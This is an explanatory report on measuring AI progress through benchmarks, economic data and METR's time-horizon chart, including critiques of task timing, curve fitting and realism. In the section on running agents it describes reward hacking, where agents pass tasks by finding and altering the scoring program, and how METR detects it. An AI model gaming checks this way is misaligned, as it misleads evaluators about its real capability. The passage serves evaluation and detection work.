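# Measuring AI progress with task-completion and economic data

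## What counts as evidence of AI capability

Measuring AI progress means finding out what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions or write code. When connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, they can also carry out longer jobs as "agents". Researchers have usually tracked them with standard tests, but there is now also evidence about how long a job a model can finish, whether a client would accept its work, how many firms pay for AI, and whether employment or national output has changed.

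Capability here means what a system can do when someone sets it up well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Nobody can observe this directly, so every figure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for capability, as a school grade is for what a pupil has learned.

### Benchmarks and what they lose

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known older benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score tracks the phenomenon. One of their examples of weak construct validity is a mathematics exam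 written for students without calculators. Examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions from many fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced it, reported that the best model on the full set was OpenAI's o1, with 8%. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 74.2% for the model of that name, released in November 2026. That is a large change in under two years, but it is harder to say how much the models improved, because the two scores also differ in other ways.

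One difference is that Fable 5.2 had tools, while the description of the 2025 set-up doesn't mention any. A comparison that R&D World (2026) compiled in June gives scores for four models with and without tools, and tools added about 5 to 11 points. A gain of that size would account for less than half of the rise.

The starting figure is also odd. Phan and colleagues kept a question only if leading models of the time failed it, and they describe the low early scores as partly a result of design. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases observed were chosen in a way related to the outcome. A new model of equal ability that played no part in the filtering would miss a somewhat different set of questions and so score a little higher. Some of the first few points of improvement therefore didn't require a more capable model, but the filter can't explain 74%.

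Selecting questions that models fail also lets faulty questions through, because good models will tend to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the exam, sorts its defects into errors in the question, in the answer and in the worked solution. Because of these defects, a model that answers every question correctly would score below 100%, and a model at 74.2% has less than 25.8 points left to gain.

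A test's ceiling matters because the test can no longer distinguish between systems that score close to it, a problem called saturation. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an earlier benchmark made up of multiple-choice questions on a broad range of subjects. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is near 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

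*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this idea with a saturation index, exp(−R²). R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary with a different random draw of questions. The index is near 1 when luck alone could explain the gap and near 0 when the leading models' scores clearly differ. To keep very large tests from dominating the comparison, the paper calculates the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. In an invented example with 2,500 questions, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%, R is about 0.35 and the index is 0.88, which the paper classes as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scores 80% instead, R is 1.76 and the index falls to 0.05.

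Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had a saturation score of 0.7 or above. This score measures how far a test has lost its power to separate models. It doesn't show whether the models have mastered the subject, though sometimes they have. A saturated test still shows that the models can do at least those tasks, but it can't show how much more they can do. Humanity's Last Exam is not yet saturated, with the four models scored in Anthropic's table ranging from 57.2% to 74.2%.

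Scores can also rise because a model has trained on the test, or on something close to it. Roughly two in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from older benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the questions already appear in the training text. Akhtar and colleagues point to SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI found that scores on it increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code during training, and that some of the automatic checks rejected working solutions. Exposure raises scores without any gain in capability, while faulty checks lower them, so a flat trend on such a test could have many causes. Keeping the questions private should limit exposure, but Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, though, which is too few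 to settle much.

Benchmarks also tend to be narrow. Fewer than 10% of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues use complete real-world tasks. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have known answers that a grader can check, and Phan and colleagues caution that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research. Work is messier than an exam because, as Lee observes, workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and other people, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good.

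### From capability to economic effect

One alternative to exams is to look at the economy. If AI can do valuable work, somebody should be getting value from it. But technical ability alone doesn't change employment. The model also has to be reliable and cheap enough to use. A firm has to build it into its work, and other firms have to do the same, before output changes. The number of jobs may change after that. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July 2026 Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen, uses a similar order, from capabilities and costs to investment and adoption, and then to productivity and labor.

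Economic data need not move in step with test scores, and one reason is that errors compound over the steps of a task. In a hypothetical example, an insurer wants AI to settle claims that each take ten steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The model gets only about 35% of whole claims right, which makes it useless to the insurer. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it gets about 90% of claims right and becomes far more useful. The insurer may notice nothing for a long time before that, even as the model improves.

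A model's list price is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, as Soto and colleagues also point out. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports average costs per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough for a real project to accept. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 on the "High" effort setting and $44.70 on "Max", where it scored lower than on the setting just below. Opus 5.5, a sibling model priced at half as much per unit of text, cost $12.82 at its own maximum setting and scored nearly the same as Fable did at $6.72. Anthropic also cut Fable's list price by 20% with this release, so some growth in its use may come from customers attracted by the lower price rather than by greater capability.

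An insurer that adopts an AI model has to connect it to its records, have lawyers review the arrangement and retrain its staff. Soto and colleagues call this a fixed cost of adjustment and note that nobody can observe it directly. Adoption statistics don't measure it, because they only count the share of firms that use AI at all. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and an insurer where one employee tried a chatbot would answer yes, as would an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department.

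Even extensive use of AI may not raise output. If an insurer's claims spend most of their time waiting for someone to inspect a damaged roof, the insurer will settle few extra claims by speeding up the paperwork. Soto and colleagues give this as one possible reason why experiments keep finding gains on single tasks while economy-wide productivity shows no clear break. They add that measured gains from earlier technologies of this breadth came years after the investment. The insurer might hire fewer clerks, or it might cut its prices, win customers and hire more. In either case, interest rates and the state of the economy will also affect its payroll.

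Those other causes, which could produce the same change in the data, are confounders. For example, Akhtar and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but age accounted for most of the difference. The multilingual benchmarks were on average 33 months old and the English-only ones 49, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The finding is therefore weak evidence that testing in many languages keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Confounders are harder to rule out in economic data, because nobody can look up the equivalent of a benchmark's age. Soto and colleagues warn that if productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, productivity in those industries may have been growing differently anyway.

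Each step from AI capability to economic effects adds delay and more causes unrelated to what models can do. A change in employment is therefore a worse measure of capability than a change in a test score, even though it matters more to people. Investment is a partial exception because companies build data centers for the AI they expect to have, so their spending can come before models have the capabilities to match.

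### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds. Evidence is weak when the ratio is close to 1, and stronger the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction. At exactly 1, the observation doesn't help choose between the hypotheses, however striking it may be.

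The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a visible jump in national productivity by now was 30% if AI capability is advancing fast and 15% if it is advancing slowly. No jump appears. That outcome had a 70% probability under fast progress and 85% under slow progress, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Someone who began at 50% for fast progress should drop to about 45%, a small but real update. If a jump had appeared, the ratio would have been 0.30/0.15, or 2, and the same person should have risen to about 67%.

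The lopsidedness comes from the delays. A jump this early was unlikely under both hypotheses, so its absence does little to distinguish them. Some years later, the chances of a jump might be 90% and 30%. Its absence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.70, or one to seven, and an observer who started at even odds would lower their probability of fast progress to 12.5%. "No effect in the productivity data" is therefore a much stronger argument against fast progress at the later date.

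Weak signals can be multiplied together only if they are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, and economic signals seldom are. Three independent signals at 0.82 each would combine to about 0.55. But if firms are slow to build AI into their work, productivity, wages and employment will all show little change for that one reason, and counting them as three separate findings would overstate the case.

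The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. The rise in scores from 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is overwhelming evidence that models have become better at hard questions with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence that they can run a research project unaided, because models that can't do so might well have improved as much on the exam.

### Test tasks with a different unit

Two of the best-known alternatives to benchmarks, the research group METR's time horizon and the Remote Labor Index, are also benchmarks, because each runs models through a set of tasks with a fixed rule for success. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long skilled people take. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that freelancers did for pay, and Anthropic lists it alongside Humanity's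 Last Exam in its table of benchmark results.

Task-completion and economic data introduce new units for measuring AI progress, hours of human work and dollars of paid work. These units have meaning outside the test and allow comparisons between models that are years apart. Points on MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have no common size, so progress can't be added up across the two. The older problems with benchmarks remain in a different form. When a model begins to solve the longest tasks in METR's collection, the uncertainty in its score grows sharply, whereas scores on MMLU bunch up near the maximum. Lee reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, when the hardest tasks in the collection took people about 30 hours.

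Records of AI use, company revenue, employment and national output do not come from tests, so they have no answer key that could leak into the training data and no maximum score. However, they reflect capability only indirectly. Price cuts, hiring cycles and slow adoption by firms can move them or hold them steady regardless of how capability changes.

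## METR's time-horizon chart: how it is made and what it shows

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do with little human help, is best known for a chart that plots each model's time horizon, usually for a 50% success rate, against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR has since changed the tasks and the software that runs them, but the method is largely the same.

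### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. They took 97 from HCAST, an existing collection. These cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Another 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that allow eight hours each. The other 66 take people between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these so the chart could include GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail at every task that takes a person more than a minute.

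One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make software for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task, and METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models don't train on them.

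METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

A task's official length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean fits because the rest of the method works with ratios of times rather than differences.

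METR times only successful human attempts, which left 286 of roughly 460 on HCAST. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47% but change doubling times by less than 10%. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable successful attempt. The RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so METR set their length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on them.

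### Running the agents

METR connects each model to its tools through a scaffold, software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that hosts the chart, describes the procedure. Staff first try the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix avoidable failures. They then run it six times independently on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on time and tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

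Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the scoring program and altering it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Undetected cases would raise the measured time horizon with no gain in capability, so METR looks for them with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the final scores. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens, because too small a budget would make it look weaker than it is.

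METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a threshold at about the level people reached and counts any lower score as a failure. A model can therefore improve a lot on a hard task without changing its horizon, if its score stays below the threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that this mostly affected the longest tasks, where early-2025 models often made partial progress.

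### From scores to a horizon

METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the model's 50% horizon. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when t equals h, because success and failure are then equally likely. Every doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by β, so a large β means the chance of success falls steeply as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

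Suppose h is 120 minutes and β is 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes. 2^2.31 is just under 5, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts success rates of 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

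Real models look similar. An August 2025 forum post in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.57. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.70.

Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ in reliability. If β in the example were 1 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 46 minutes, nearly twice as long. The 80% horizon is more useful for work where mistakes have serious consequences, though even 80% reliability may be too low. With β at 0.6, the example's 99% horizon would be only about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

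The formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes humans doubles. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. That is a close fit, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

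### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. The human time must also be for a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people.

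METR also disagrees with people who take the figure to mean that AI could automate half of all jobs of that length. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and security, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks also have complete instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

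A two-hour horizon also refers to the time a task takes someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues took a few real issues from METR's own code and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. An employer who wants an agent to take over an experienced programmer's two-hour job should therefore look for a horizon well above two hours.

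Succeeding "half the time" on two-hour tasks could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

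Running the agent again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks. A company that needs the same kind of two-hour job done every day could find that GPT-5 nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It couldn't predict which from the horizon, so it would have to try the model on its own work.

### The measurements so far

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. The failed runs gave some idea of what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human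 expert's time would have cost.

METR is more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI given their length, all the horizons would be too high by a similar factor, but the doubling time would hardly change. An error in the doubling time affects a forecast far more than an error in the horizon. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, the paper's trend gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by about 4.8 years.

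By the end of 2025, the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks, and only 14 tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, which it describes in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It made most of the removals and revisions because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the tasks were easy to cheat on. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest.

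METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the horizons of five of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The original-task figures are those METR used for this comparison, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears at 56 minutes rather than the 59 reported in the 2025 paper.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
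| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original task set to 131 days on the new one. This raised the estimated yearly growth in time horizons from about 4.6 times to about 6.9 times, although no model had become more capable. METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, and less to its new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

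The doubling time also depends on the starting date. On the new tasks, it was 89 days for models released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it was still 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models to calculate that figure.

METR calculates the intervals in the table by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, allowing repeats, and refits the curve, doing this thousands of times to see how much the horizon varies. Opus 4.5's interval runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. It is so wide because estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and there were few longer ones.

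The problem got worse with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With only five that it never solved, the data did little to show where the curve should fall. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values, so the figures now on the chart may differ a little from those in the table.

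On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Like other saturated tests, these tasks can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, so a trend that depends on measurements above 16 hours is uncertain.

### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks, and on November 20 it reported results on a new set, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include tasks that METR estimates would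 take people far longer than the original ones, as well as some more open-ended work that calls for judgment, on which models were weaker.

Human times are hard to obtain for tasks this long. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 30 hours would take 3,000 hours of skilled work, more than the 2,529 hours spent on all the human attempts behind the 2025 paper. Estimating the times takes less work, but errors in the estimates make the horizon wrong too. If every estimate were twice the true time, a reported horizon of 27 hours would really be 13.5 hours, though the doubling time would stay the same. If only the longest tasks had inflated estimates, the newest models' horizons would be inflated more than those of older models, and progress would look faster than it is.

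Cotra's forecasts show how quickly expectations changed during the year. In January, Cotra predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, that forecast already seemed much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, but it used a different set of tasks, so the result can't settle how good the forecast was.

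A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two rates that METR had found in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. The horizon therefore grows about 3.3 times a year with a 7-month doubling time and about 10 times a year with a 3.6-month one. Over two years, the difference compounds to growth of about 11 times at the slower rate and about 100 times at the faster one.

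If the time horizon had kept doubling every 7 months, it would have grown from 59 minutes in March 2025 to about 7 hours by November 2026. The reported 27 hours is far longer, though the change of tasks may account for some of the gap. Judging whether progress has really sped up also requires other measures.

The rates also give very different dates for when a model would reach the one-month task, which is 167 hours of work. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. A model would reach it around September 2027 if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, or around the middle of 2028 if they doubled every 7 months. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating from the models of early 2025, had expected it between late 2028 and early 2031.

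## How far the time-horizon chart can be trusted

Critics have found serious problems with the time horizons METR's chart gives for individual models, and with conclusions drawn from them about ordinary jobs. The chart's estimate of how quickly models are improving has held up much better, though it could still be wrong.

### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on how long people need for METR's tasks, and METR mostly had to guess those times for the longest tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several people had finished and tasks with both a guess and a measured time. About 80% of single attempts came within a factor of 3 of the estimated true length, and about 80% of guesses came within a factor of 4. A task that METR lists at eight hours could therefore take two.

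Random errors of this kind inflate the best models' horizons. Some tasks rank among the longest only because METR overestimated their length, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The figure is rough, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the leading models.

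Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That justifies discounting some failures, but not ignoring them all.

Besides counting the failures, ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Horizons rose or fell by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon would become about 23 or 4 hours, but the doubling time again barely changed.

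The doubling time is reliable only if the errors in task length are about equally large for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR had, the hard tasks would look too short, and models would be improving faster than the chart shows. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

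Suppose METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two but got the short ones right. Models that seemed to go from 1 hour to 16 hours (four doublings) would really have reached only 8 hours (three doublings), so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8 months. For the real doubling time to be seven months, the older rate, METR would have to have overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of nearly four on average. Individual estimates are sometimes that far off, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were, and in the same direction.

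### The fitted curve and the choice of tasks

Even if the human times were perfect, a model's horizon would depend on the curve METR fits to its results. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

In one demonstration, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results stay inside METR's published intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is only mildly reassuring.

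A few tasks can also change a model's horizon a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes (shash42, 2025, *How to game the METR plot*). It had failed every task between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, most of them from hacking contests. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

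Despite that drop, the model's gain was probably real. Anthropic told METR that the model hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that it had memorized them. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning optimization problems in RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimization in general. But METR's method turned a gain on one kind of problem into nearly five extra hours on the chart.

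### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. It is natural to read the two as equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested that reading with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one:

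log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI system's ability, and t is the task's human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every system. It can curve but can't decrease as human time increases. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line.

Because all 26 systems share one f, each system's results help to show how hard the tasks are. If 20-minute tasks were much harder for AI than 3-minute tasks, systems that managed the 3-minute ones should often have failed the 20-minute ones. This happened much less in METR's data than the straight line predicts, so the fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

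On the flat stretch, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens a system's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian find that a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have fairly similar chances of success at every task length. Rising from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, so it should be tested on results that weren't used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted results for the fifth. The flexible curve did better on average than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of those systems the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval.

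This problem affects the GPT-4 era of the chart more than recent years. For the strongest systems, the straight and flexible versions nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, α, match METR's published horizons almost exactly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). The steady rise on METR's chart therefore describes growing ability on these tasks well, even where the minutes on the axis are misleading.

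Nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. A small improvement could take models from week-long to month-long horizons if f has another flat stretch there, but if f is steep, horizons could grow slowly even as models got much better.

### How failure builds up during a task

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. An agent might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length grew by a fixed amount, and this half-life would equal its 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed at 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. METR's type of curve, with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, gives 35% and 23% for the same tasks.

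Later fits suggested that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. In 2026 Ord revised the idea and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. If so, an agent that had not failed in the first few hours of a long task would be likely to finish it.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the chart can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. For example, the pattern would appear if half of all tasks were easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, even though the failure rate would be constant within every task.

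| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% |

With a single constant failure rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. Starting from 58% at one hour, success would fall to 34% at two hours, 12% at four and 1% at eight. The averages in the table fall much more slowly because they mix easy and hard tasks. Success on the hard tasks becomes rare as length increases, so nearly all the successes at eight hours are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the failure rate declines.

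Zhao proves that the type of curve METR uses is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's first published results meet this condition, as its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, about 18% of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Running an agent several times on the same task helps test whether its failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, the chance of two successes in a row at one hour is 45%, the same as the average chance of one success at two hours. Likewise, the horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.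 Taken at face value, this result means that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

But this reasoning assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task on its own. Zhao tested this with two open models on an artificial task where a program could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. How failure builds up over a long task therefore remains an open question. METR's 50% horizons don't depend on the answer, but anyone who uses them to decide how often to check on an agent during a long job has to guess it.

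The 80% horizon is also uncertain because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a separate difficulty for each task. In that fit, the 80% horizon for a typical task of a given length differs by about a factor of ten from the 80% horizon for all tasks of that length together.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

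People often use the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's 2026 essay in the AI publication Transformer, objects to this use. Defenders of the chart often argue that other benchmarks show similar growth when researchers convert them to time horizons. Witkin replied on Transformer's site that those benchmarks have many of the same faults. He said that people guessed many of the task times, the tasks are about as unrealistic as METR's, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks.

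Witkin is right that agreement among tests with shared faults is weak confirmation. But a shared fault would have to grow over time to create a false trend, and unrealistic tasks or bad time estimates don't obviously do that. Training might introduce a fault that does grow. Companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a program can check the result. As METR acknowledges, any task a program can grade can also become training material, so it is hard to build such a test without overstating real-world performance. If companies do more of this training each year, time horizons could grow faster than models' ability to do ordinary work.

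Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", ways in which real work tends to differ from test tasks. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, which suggests that progress has not been limited to tidy tasks. However, all of METR's tasks are self-contained, so even the messy ones leave out much of what makes a job difficult.

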